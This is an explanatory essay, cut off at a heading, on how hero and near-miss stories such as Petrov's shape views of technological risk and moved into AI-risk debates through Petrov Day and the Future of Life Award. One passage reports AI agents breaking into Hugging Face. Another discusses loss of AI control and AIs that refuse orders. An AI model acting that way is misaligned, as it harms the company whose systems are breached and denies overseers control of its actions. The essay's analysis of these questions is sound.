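# How stories of moral exemplars and near misses shape what engineers and the public think about technological risk

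## What are these stories, and what are they meant to teach?

People who work on dangerous technologies or campaign about them tell the same few stories about real events. In some, an officer, scientist or engineer does the right thing under pressure, and in others a disaster almost happens. Most of the famous ones come from nuclear weapons or engineering, but people now also tell them when discussing artificial intelligence (AI). The tellers usually want listeners to take a danger seriously and know how to behave if they face it, though the stories could make listeners better or worse at judging risk.

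The best known story is about Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. In the popular version, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983 when a siren went off and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The satellite warning system showed one American missile on its way, then four more, and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov's orders were to report an attack, and Soviet protocol was to answer one with nuclear weapons. He had minutes to decide. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, so he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had landed. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm, and Petrov, in this version, had saved the world. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Physics Today's *Nuclear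 false alarm* (2016) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* all give this account, with small variations. More careful writers say only that he "may have" saved the world, and specialists dispute how close to war it was.

Vasily Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer aboard a submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. His captain thought American ships were attacking and wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at them, and Arkhipov, who had a veto, said no. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017), which announced a $50,000 prize to his family, credits him with preventing nuclear war "single-handedly", though accounts of what happened on board differ.

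Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the Challenger launch of January 1986, he warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026). The day before the launch, he and four other engineers argued that the rubber seals in the rocket joints might fail in the cold. Managers at the company and at NASA overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

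William LeMessurier designed the steel skeleton of the Citicorp tower in Manhattan. In 1978, when the building was already occupied, he worked out that a strong diagonal wind could tear its joints apart. He told the owners and the city, and welders fixed the joints at night during the hurricane season. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a *New Yorker* article, brought the story to the public. According to the trade magazine ENR, a newer book gives a less flattering account of LeMessurier's part in it.

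Joseph Rotblat's story differs from the others because it has no near miss. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would get one first. He left at the end of 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat moved into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss the control of nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

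Rotblat first gave his reasons for leaving forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), and they are less tidy than the summary. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from that essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr about a coming arms race added to his unease. Most of his colleagues stayed on. Some wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers, but he thought the majority were content to let others decide how their work would be used. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. The charges did not hold up, but the chief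 still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### People to imitate, and disasters that almost happened

A moral exemplar is a person whom others hold up as a model of how to act well. In these stories, the exemplar is usually an engineer, scientist, officer or employee. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. Many stories contain only one of the two. Rotblat and Boisjoly are exemplars without a near miss, because the Manhattan Project went on to build its bomb and Challenger was lost.

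Some near misses have nobody to admire. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told Pentagon officials about an accident in North Carolina involving two nuclear bombs. Drollette quotes him as saying that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Nobody in that story made a brave decision that others could copy, but analysts still find such cases useful. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, lists thirteen near misses of accidental or unauthorized detonation, reasoning that when an event is very rare, the times it could have happened are some of the only evidence available.

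The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, keeps a collection of such stories for screenwriters. Its title, *Heroes and Hiccups*, makes the same division between exemplars and near misses. The list includes a lost bomb in Georgia, a bear that almost set off a world war, and a nun who broke into a nuclear facility. It also includes Petrov, who, like Arkhipov and LeMessurier, could go under either heading. The full headline of Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) combines the two by also calling Petrov "the Man Who Saved the World". In nearly all of the best-known stories, a catastrophe almost happened and somebody helped prevent it.

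These stories are also narratives, meaning accounts of particular people and events in sequence rather than statistics or general argument. Morgenstern uses both narrative and statistics. One statistic is LeMessurier's calculation that a storm strong enough to break the tower's weakest joint had a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving in any given year. The narrative includes the phone call from a student that started him thinking, the days he spent alone with the wind-tunnel figures on an island in Maine, and the hurricane that headed for New York and then turned out to sea.

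The same episode illustrates risk perception, which is how likely and how bad people feel a danger to be. This may be very different from the calculated estimate. While LeMessurier was working from his estimate of one in sixteen, the bank repeated in a press release the engineers' assurance that there was "no danger", and a strike then closed the city's main newspapers. Presumably most of the office workers felt no danger as they came in every morning to a building that crews had been welding until four o'clock.

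### Three claims in one story

Someone who tells a story of the double type usually makes three claims: the danger is real, one person can decide the outcome, and you should act as that person did. Jakob Staberg, who produced a film about Petrov, made all three in a short tribute published by the Future of Life Institute (2017). He said that Petrov saved the world and that the nuclear threat is still very real, and he hoped Petrov's actions would inspire others to take a stand. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, extended the claims to future technologies when it honoured Arkhipov. He said that this century will probably bring technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and so "we will badly need more people like Arkhipov". He named no technology, but the institute supports research on AI safety, and AI risk (the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, from present misuse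 and accidents to the loss of human control) is one of the dangers people now apply these stories to.

Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them as a group just because they appear together.

The danger in Boisjoly's case was real, and many people think engineers should act as he did, but he did not decide the outcome. He "fought, but lost", as Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* puts it. Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus* (2012) argues that this should make no difference to what we think of him, because he did what he could and had bad luck. That seems right, so the case for imitating someone need not depend on whether they changed anything. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb either, and since he had to keep his reasons to himself, his example could hardly have swayed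 the colleagues he left behind.

If Soviet commanders would have waited for confirmation from ground radar whatever Petrov told them, then he did not save the world, and the world was not one phone call away from war. Even so, he had good reason to doubt the alert, and calling it false was the right thing to do.

Someone can also decide the outcome in a way that others should not copy. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that he had never been sure the alert was false and put the odds at 50-50. An officer who dismissed every alert on those odds would be wrong about half the time. There is a decent argument for dismissing them anyway, because retaliating against a false alert would start a nuclear war, and retaliating against a real one would not stop the missiles already in the air. But that argument depends on the consequences of each mistake, and it does not apply to a nurse deciding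 whether to silence a heart monitor.

People who agree that Petrov decided the outcome still disagree about what to do about it. *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (Tegmark, 2018) describes a ceremony in New York at which several guests drew lessons from that night in 1983. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, praised Petrov's courageous judgement. The mathematician Hannah Fry took the story as a reason to keep a human in the loop when algorithms make decisions. Beatrice Fihn, who campaigned for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, agreed that Petrov had saved everyone, but concluded that "we cannot continue relying on luck and heroes" and took the story as a reason to eliminate the situation that had made his decision necessary.

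Researchers who study near misses tend to be closer to Fihn's view. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of cases in which nuclear weapons came close to use, Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) found that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. Yet they advise governments to buy time for decisions, involve more people in them, and avoid large military exercises when tension is high. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) catalogues incidents and ends by calling for missiles to be taken off hair-trigger alert. Both works rely heavily on the claim that the danger is real, but neither asks readers to become heroes.

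The lesson of "act as that person did" also depends on who describes what the person did. In Tegmark's account, Petrov ignored algorithms and followed his gut instinct. In Physics Today's, he reasoned that a real attack would come as a barrage, distrusted the satellite system, and noted that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing. In *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, he waited for corroborating evidence. One reader therefore learns to trust a hunch over a machine, while another learns nearly the opposite, to check one instrument against a second, independent one.

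The stories also differ in what happens to engineers who do the right thing. LeMessurier liked to tell his Harvard students that the most wonderful part of his story was that "when I did it nothing bad happened". The abstract of Morgenstern's 1997 version of the article, for a journal of engineering education, presents LeMessurier's conduct as the ideal meaning of the word "professional". Boisjoly, by contrast, said that NASA tried to blackball him from the industry, in an interview recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). He spent seventeen years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on ethics. A student who hears only one of these stories will have a poor idea of what can happen to engineers who speak up.

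### What better judgement would mean

We should say a story improved someone's judgement only if they are now better calibrated about the danger, understand its causes better, or act better when it matters. A story can move or frighten listeners without having any of these effects.

Calibration is agreement between how likely someone thinks events are and how often they happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them will happen. LeMessurier himself loosely described his estimate, a one-in-sixteen chance each year of a storm that could bring the tower down, as "sixteen years to failure". This does not mean that the tower would collapse in year sixteen. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such storm is about 6 per cent in the first year and 1 − (15/16)^16, or about 64 per cent, over sixteen years.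 (His estimate for a year in which the tower's motion damper kept working was one in fifty-five.) A reader of the article could overestimate the danger by believing that the tower was bound to fall that autumn, or underestimate it by still thinking that a finished skyscraper cannot be in danger. For nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, there is no run of past cases to check estimates against, so we can only ask whether people who hear a story move their estimates in the right direction, and by an amount that the evidence in it supports.

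LeMessurier's honesty can teach engineers what to do once someone has found an error, but understanding what caused the Citicorp danger might help them catch a similar one themselves. The danger came from several decisions that looked harmless one at a time. The building code required a check only against winds that hit a face squarely, and LeMessurier's braces were more sensitive to diagonal ones. The steel company proposed bolts in place of welds, and his New York office agreed without telling him. His team also classed the braces in a way that exempted them from a standard safety margin. Diagonal winds increased the load on the bolts by a much larger percentage than they increased the wind's pull, because the building's weight presses the joints together and the bolts hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. A diagonal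 wind raises the pull by 40 per cent, to 140, so the bolts must hold 65, which is 160 per cent more.

Conduct means what people do when they face danger: whether they check, report, refuse to sign, or leave a working safeguard alone. The outcome is a poor guide to conduct, since Boisjoly acted well and the shuttle was still lost.

A story can help with one of these and harm another. For example, a control-room operator might believe that alarms are never wrong. If she hears the gut-instinct version of the Petrov story, she learns, correctly, that some are, and her estimate of how often alarms are false improves. But the following week, a real alarm might feel wrong to her, and she might switch it off without checking a second instrument.

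## How did Cold War heroes come to be cited in debates about AI?

Stanislav Petrov's children did not hear about the 1983 false alarm until 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family for an article. Their mother had died the year before and may never have known, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2018* (2018). Petrov is now well known among people who worry about AI, some of whom gather every September to read his story aloud by candlelight. His story seems to have reached them largely through a few bloggers and one charity.

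### Petrov Day

On 26 September 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in reasoning, that people celebrate the date as Petrov Day. In *9/26 is Petrov Day* (2007), he told the story in a few paragraphs, noted that Petrov was living on a pension of $200 a month, and hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars would one day be as famous as Britney Spears. The post does not mention AI, although Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that machines smarter than humans could wipe us out. Two days later, Kimer (2007) recommended the post on another blog, in *Petrov Day*.

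Several of Yudkowsky's readers had never heard of Petrov. The economist Robin Hanson asked how to send him money. Carl Shulman, another reader, thought Petrov's poverty set a terrible incentive for the next person in his position, and suggested a prize for averting very large disasters, with Petrov as the first winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* later brought AI risk to a wide audience, liked the idea and promised a small donation. Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which named a room after Petrov, according to the EA Forum, and another after Vasily Arkhipov. In a passage from the KRAB Archive's *Two Who Saved the World*, Bostrom told an interviewer that the two men "may have saved more lives than most of the statesmen we celebrate on stamps".

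Only a small circle of people still knew of Petrov when his death became news in 2017. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* said that most Americans had never heard of him.

Yudkowsky had written that Petrov called the alarm false "based solely on" his belief that the United States would not attack with five missiles. A reader soon pointed out that Petrov had given other reasons, including that ground radar had not detected any missiles. Fifteen years later, *9/26 is Petrov Day* (Lizka, 2022) reposted the original text on the EA Forum with "solely" unchanged, and another reader made the same correction. The simpler version persisted despite the correction even among people unusually keen on accuracy, and it presumably persists more easily elsewhere.

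The candlelight ceremonies began in 2014, when Jim Babcock wrote a guide for small gatherings. Their stated purpose is to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient", meaning that people feel the danger. Babcock meant the ceremony for people who already knew about such risks and thought them worth preventing, rather than for sceptics.

The participants take turns reading a history of humanity and light a candle for each great step, such as language, writing and science. They also write down the name of the oldest relative they can remember and something surprising they learned that week, and put the papers in a pile. When they read about Arkhipov's submarine, someone holds the candle of industry over the pile. They do this again when they read about Petrov's bunker, with the candle close enough that a twitch could start a fire, and everyone holds their breath. The later readings are about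 AI, and an unlit candle represents future technology.

This could plausibly influence people, but it would influence them just as much if their beliefs about the danger were wrong. Babcock included one reminder that such beliefs can be mistaken, a confident prediction from the 1960s that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, which the guide introduces as a disaster that never came. But most of the evening encourages people to believe in the danger.

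People keep revising the Petrov Day readings. In September 2026 a LessWrong user called laniakea assembled *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026) and cut most of the research papers on AI, because the friends who would be coming were not interested in AI risk. The booklet still includes an AI incident alongside the nuclear ones. Its additions included the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Hugging Face incident. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

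### The button

Some groups added a large red button to the ceremony. *Petrov Day* (Arnold, 2016) described two ways of using it. If a group met alone, pressing the button ended its own party. If groups in two cities paired up, pressing it ended the other group's party after a two-minute countdown, which gave that group time to retaliate.

LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, moved the button online in 2019. Its operators put a red button on the front page and sent secret codes to 125 trusted users. Anyone who entered a valid code would take the page down for a day. Pace (2019) reported in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some by accident, and eighteen of them entered codes, none of them valid. One recipient considered selling his access and putting the money to good use, but others talked him out of it.

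In 2020 the operators of LessWrong sent 270 users codes that could take down the site's front page. Pace (2020), in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, told the recipients that he was trusting them not to use the codes. That morning one of them, Chris Leong, received a message from someone who had no connection with the operators but used an account called "petrov_day_admin_account". The sender told him that he belonged to a special group of thirty, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes later, and the front page went down.

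Leong said he had thought of the game as a bit of fun and had never chosen to play. One of the operators replied that he was disappointed, because he cared about whether people could coordinate to leave the site alone. Others thought the operators had no right to stake people's reputations on a game without asking them.

The failed exercise seems closer to what Petrov faced than the successful one in 2019, when recipients only had to do nothing. Leong received an alarming message with a deadline from a source that looked official. The original instructions had come by email as well as through the site, but the new ones came only through the site. This was a reason for doubt, much like the missing radar confirmation in 1983. He looked at the public discussion but did not ask there because he doubted that anyone would answer in time.

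The following year, LessWrong and the EA Forum each gave a hundred people the power to take down the other group's site, and neither site went down. Ruby, in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021), still called the exercise a failure because the organisers had not found two hundred people who wanted to take part. The result is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because about half of the two hundred may not have known they had this power. Seventy of the EA Forum's recipients opened the email that day, but only thirty of LessWrong's did, perhaps because of spam filters.

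Recipients who objected to the exercise could either do nothing, which meant cooperating with it, or press the button and risk their reputations and perhaps their job prospects. Ruby accepted this, and apologised for a letter that newcomers could have mistaken for an invitation to a murder-mystery game. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), the organisers at the EA Forum also apologised to anyone who had found the activity stressful.

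A deeper complaint was that the exercise taught the wrong lesson. Petrov disobeyed his instructions at some risk to himself, whereas the exercise rewarded people for doing as the organisers asked and threatened to shame anyone who did not. Ruby conceded that it is hard for a game to represent using your own judgement against pressure, but still thought the central thing about Petrov was that he did not press the button. One critic answered that the same is true of Stalin, Mao and every other leader of a nuclear power since 1945. The critic seems right, since hardly anyone wants to start a nuclear war for no reason. Petrov was unusual because he judged well when his orders and instruments favoured the opposite decision.

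The organisers changed the rules several times after that. In 2022 anyone with enough karma, the score that users earn from one another's votes, could press the button anonymously, and the required score fell during the day. The front page went down after less than three hours. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (Ruby, 2022) traced this to a mistake in hastily written code that let users with a score of exactly zero press the button. The operators restored the page, and somebody took it down again after the required score had fallen below 300. None of the 335 users with more than 300 karma who visited that day had pressed the button.

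In 2023 the organisers asked users to choose the most important virtue of Petrov Day, and in 2024 they ran a role-play. Over 300 people opted in. Ten of the players were generals on two opposing sides who could launch missiles, and two were "Petrovs", who saw unreliable readings every hour and had to report whether an attack was under way. Nobody launched anything, but *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) describes a near miss. During a site outage, one Petrov sent word to report an attack if the reading passed a certain number. Ben Pace, Arnold's co-organiser, estimated that this had about a 40 per cent chance of producing a false report. The organisers did not know about the message and skipped that hour because of the outage.

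We can learn little from the exercises about how people would behave with real weapons or real AI systems, since the worst outcome was a day without a web page. In 2019 one participant worried that success would create a false sense of security. Another replied that some members of the community already had influence over AI, and that taking part might help them understand such choices when they came. That is plausible, but nobody has checked whether taking part helped.

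### A prize for preventing disasters

Ten years after Shulman suggested a prize, the Future of Life Institute created one. It is unclear whether his comment influenced that decision. According to its *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), the institute gives the Future of Life Award to people who made today's world "dramatically better than it might otherwise have been" without much recognition at the time.

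| Year | Winners | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasily Arkhipov | Refusing to launch a nuclear torpedo in 1962 |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Calling the 1983 alert false |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the treaty banning biological weapons |
| 2020 | Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege | Helping to eradicate smallpox |
| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
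| 2022 | Carl Sagan and seven others | Discovering and publicising nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause |
| 2023 | The makers of *WarGames* and *The Day After* | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through storytelling |
| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman and Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety |

Only Arkhipov and Petrov won for a decision in a crisis. Most of the later winners spent years on research, campaigns or public health programmes. The 2023 winners worked on two films from 1983: *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly sets off a nuclear war by hacking into a military computer, and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The institute credits the films with changing Ronald Reagan's policies, a claim that needs separate evidence.

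The 2024 award completed the move from nuclear weapons to AI by giving AI safety researchers the same honour as Arkhipov and Petrov. The institute has an interest in that comparison because it campaigns for AI regulation. On the page with its obituary of Petrov, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Has Died* (Conn, 2017), it calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank and links to a poll on regulating AI and a statement praising AI whistleblowers. This doesn't make the winners less deserving, but readers of the obituary should know that the institute also hopes to change minds about AI.

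### Parallels from the Manhattan Project

Petrov and Arkhipov refused to use weapons that others had built. AI researchers who wonder whether they should build something tend to look further back, to the physicists of the Manhattan Project.

One of these heroes is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing results that could help Germany make a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

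People in AI have used Szilard for different purposes. In 2015 Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a case study of him by Katja Grace, as part of an effort to learn whether people can usefully prepare for a dangerous technology years in advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retold the graphite story in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* to argue that American AI companies should guard their methods more closely so that China could not catch up. Szilard's life supports either use, depending on the period cited. He tried to keep fission secret, but he also helped write Einstein's letter urging President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, and in 1945 he organised a petition against dropping it on Japan without warning.

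Another parallel is the calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and causing further fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if the burning region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it through radiation. Hans Bethe concluded that it would not, and Teller and two colleagues later reported that the losses exceeded the gains across the temperatures they studied.

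In 2025, Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and three of his students called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superhuman system. They named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, who had weighed the danger of runaway fusion before the first atomic bomb test. The analogy is a reasonable argument for calculating the risk before running the experiment, but it is misleading about how the calculation would go. The physicists could compare two rates using laws they mostly understood, but nobody has an equivalent equation for an AI system.

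Such calculations were not safe to trust, even when the physics was good. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pairs this calculation with a mistake about lithium that caused an American test in 1954 to yield about fifteen megatons, when its designers had predicted about six.

Many AI researchers know these episodes from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 2023 Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that it had become a favourite book in the field. That summer Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* visited Anthropic, a leading AI company, and found that some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

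Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out that same month, and Nolan said in interviews that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already compared his company's ambitions to the Manhattan Project. After seeing the film, he complained that it would not inspire children to become physicists. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, used to answer questions about its dangers by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. In 2023, after leaving Google, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer says this.

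Oppenheimer can stand for scientific ambition or for regret at where it led. Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, seems the obvious model for someone who thinks a technology should not be built. People who are still building AI prefer to compare themselves with Oppenheimer, perhaps because he stayed on the project.

### Who should be able to refuse?

People who apply Petrov's story to AI agree that somebody should be able to refuse an order but disagree about who. Hannah Fry's answer was a human in the loop, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants humans involved in the use of weapons. According to Zvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Amodei hopes a person would refuse or report an illegal order, which an AI that always obeys would not do. The subject came up during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Internet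 Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, drew the opposite lesson in spring 2026, that we should build AI that can refuse an order. One good reason to want this is that if AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could give a monstrous order and there might be nobody left below him to refuse it.

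Operators do not fully control an AI that refuses orders, and losing control of AI is one of the things that people who tell the Petrov story fear most. Ruby proposed a rule for humans that might help with this problem, which is to use their own judgement to avoid destructive actions but not to rely on it alone to take them. An AI that followed this rule could decline to fire a missile but could not decide by itself to fire one.

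The rule works less well where doing nothing is also destructive. If an AI controlled missile defences and wrongly decided that an attack was a false alarm, its refusal to fire would leave a city undefended. Another officer in Petrov's place might have judged differently, but copies of one model at every military post could all make the same mistake at once. A human in the loop offers some protection against that, though someone who has two minutes and sees only the AI's own summary is there mainly to take the blame. To be useful, the person needs time to think and another source of information.

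### Was Petrov just in the right place?

Some people in the effective altruism movement think Petrov was a poor choice of hero. One member argued that he just happened to be in the right place at the right time, and so offers no lessons to people who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Carl Sagan would be a better choice on this view, because he studied the effects of nuclear war, worked out how to explain them, and may have influenced Mikhail Gorbachev. Petrov might have agreed that he was there by chance. In the obituary by Conn, the producer Jakob Staberg recalls him saying that he was just "at the right place at the right time".

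Sagan has drawbacks too. Another member replied that scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, and that some people think the early research leaned towards alarm to promote disarmament. The first member accepted much of this but still preferred Sagan, because people can choose to do what he did but can't arrange to be on duty during a false alarm.

Petrov was on shift that night by luck, but he had prepared for what he did. He had written operating instructions for the system, and he said that he thought about the responsibility of starting a world war whenever he came on duty. Alexei Turchin, commenting on Yudkowsky's original post, suggested that an officer who had not helped write the instructions would have followed them. We cannot know that, but someone who had helped write the procedure would plausibly be quicker to see where it could go wrong.

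This makes Petrov a useful model for the fairly small group of people who operate or guard dangerous systems, such as an engineer on night duty at an AI company who sees an agent doing something strange and has instructions to let it run. A student deciding what to research, or a campaigner deciding what to say, would learn more from studying Sagan, including his possible mistakes.

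## Are the famous stories accurate?

Researchers have rechecked the stories of Petrov, Arkhipov and LeMessurier, and none seems to have happened quite as people usually tell it. Petrov's decision mattered less than the popular version suggests, because there were several levels of command above him and a cautious launch procedure. Arkhipov probably did calm a captain who had called for a nuclear torpedo, but the famous vote is missing from the most detailed account of that night. LeMessurier's tower may never have been in danger from the diagonal winds that frightened him, and he misled the public about the repairs.

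### Petrov and the commanders above him

Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that Soviet planners chose in the late 1960s to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. In the popular version of the Petrov story, the Soviet Union was ready to fire its missiles as soon as its warning system detected an attack, so one word from Petrov could have started a nuclear war. According to Podvig, the planners considered this policy, known as launch on warning, but rejected it. They had no radars close enough to the United States to give leaders time for a decision, and the American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ones in their silos, so the Soviet Union could wait.

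A satellite alarm went first to the centre where Petrov was on duty, which handled only the satellites. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff ranked above it. Only the General Staff could begin to act on an alarm. Its duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's leaders, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they took the alarm seriously, they could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command.

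The preliminary command only made the command system able to carry out a launch order, which it physically could not do in peacetime. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to launch only after that confirmation. Podvig thinks they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident.

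On the night of the alarm, the computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. The alarm seems to have gone up to the General Staff automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite pictures. Petrov told the army command post that he thought the alarm was false, and his assessment also went up the chain. His superiors therefore probably had the alarm already, and he gave them a reason to disregard it.

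Podvig thinks the alarm would probably have been recognised as false without Petrov. He has found no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on it, and if it had acted, it would at most have issued the preliminary command.

Earlier false alarms support this view. In January 1978 a senior party official visited a radar station in the Far East, and the commander put on a demonstration by running the main computer in training mode. He did not warn his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. In March 1979 the system mistook data on an American missile, which operators used for calibration, for a real attack. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure, and neither has a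 famous hero. In the mid-1970s a technical fault also sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on alert, and only one of them obeyed. (Seven minutes is still not a comfortable margin.)

The main gap in Podvig's argument, which he acknowledges, is that hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also describes what the procedure required, but frightened leaders do not always follow it, and the system would technically have let them launch on warning alone. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was also preparing to fire back while an attack was still under way, although this too depended on detecting explosions first.

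The preliminary command would also have made a launch easier, because it allowed a reserve command post to order one if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. This would have removed one barrier, meaning a human or technical check that can stop an error from becoming a disaster. How much this would have raised the chance of war depends on how reliable the remaining barriers were.

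Other writers have rated the danger higher. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, called the incident "all but disastrous". They wrote that the arrangements for authorising a launch in 1983 were unclear. Podvig's later description of those arrangements draws heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces. Podvig seems to have learned more and lowered his estimate.

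David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed Petrov, tells the story from inside the bunker in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and sets it in a very tense autumn. Lewis and Pelopidas include it among the cases in their study for the think tank Chatham House. Podvig accepts Petrov's account of that night and uses Hoffman's interview. The disagreement is mostly about what the commanders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and there is little direct evidence on that.

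There is also a good argument for keeping Petrov in the story. Podvig thinks the danger was low partly because Soviet operators, including Petrov, knew their warning systems were unreliable and treated alarms with suspicion. If they had all trusted the alarms, the levels above Petrov would have offered less protection than they seem to on paper.

One reason people often give for Petrov's decision, that ground radar showed no missiles, is weaker than it looks. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites perhaps 30. So for roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. If he decided within a few minutes, a blank radar screen was very little evidence of a false alarm.

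His better reasons were the satellite pictures, the small number of missiles and his doubts about a new system. The pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were not a fully independent check, but they helped because the fault was in how the software processed the signal. Forden and colleagues think the sunlight came off high clouds over a missile base in Montana. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep such light out, but near the equinox the sun, the base and the satellite lined up, and the shallow angle made the problem worse.

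Podvig still thinks Petrov judged well and deserves the praise he gets. The system's designers were proud that a computer rather than a person assessed each signal, so it took courage to tell a superior that the computer was wrong. Petrov could not have known whether anybody above him would catch the mistake.

A similar alarm might not be as harmless today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that Russia may have added this partly to keep opponents guessing, and that the actual procedure may not have changed much. But he thinks false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia did move to launch on warning.

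### Arkhipov on the conning tower

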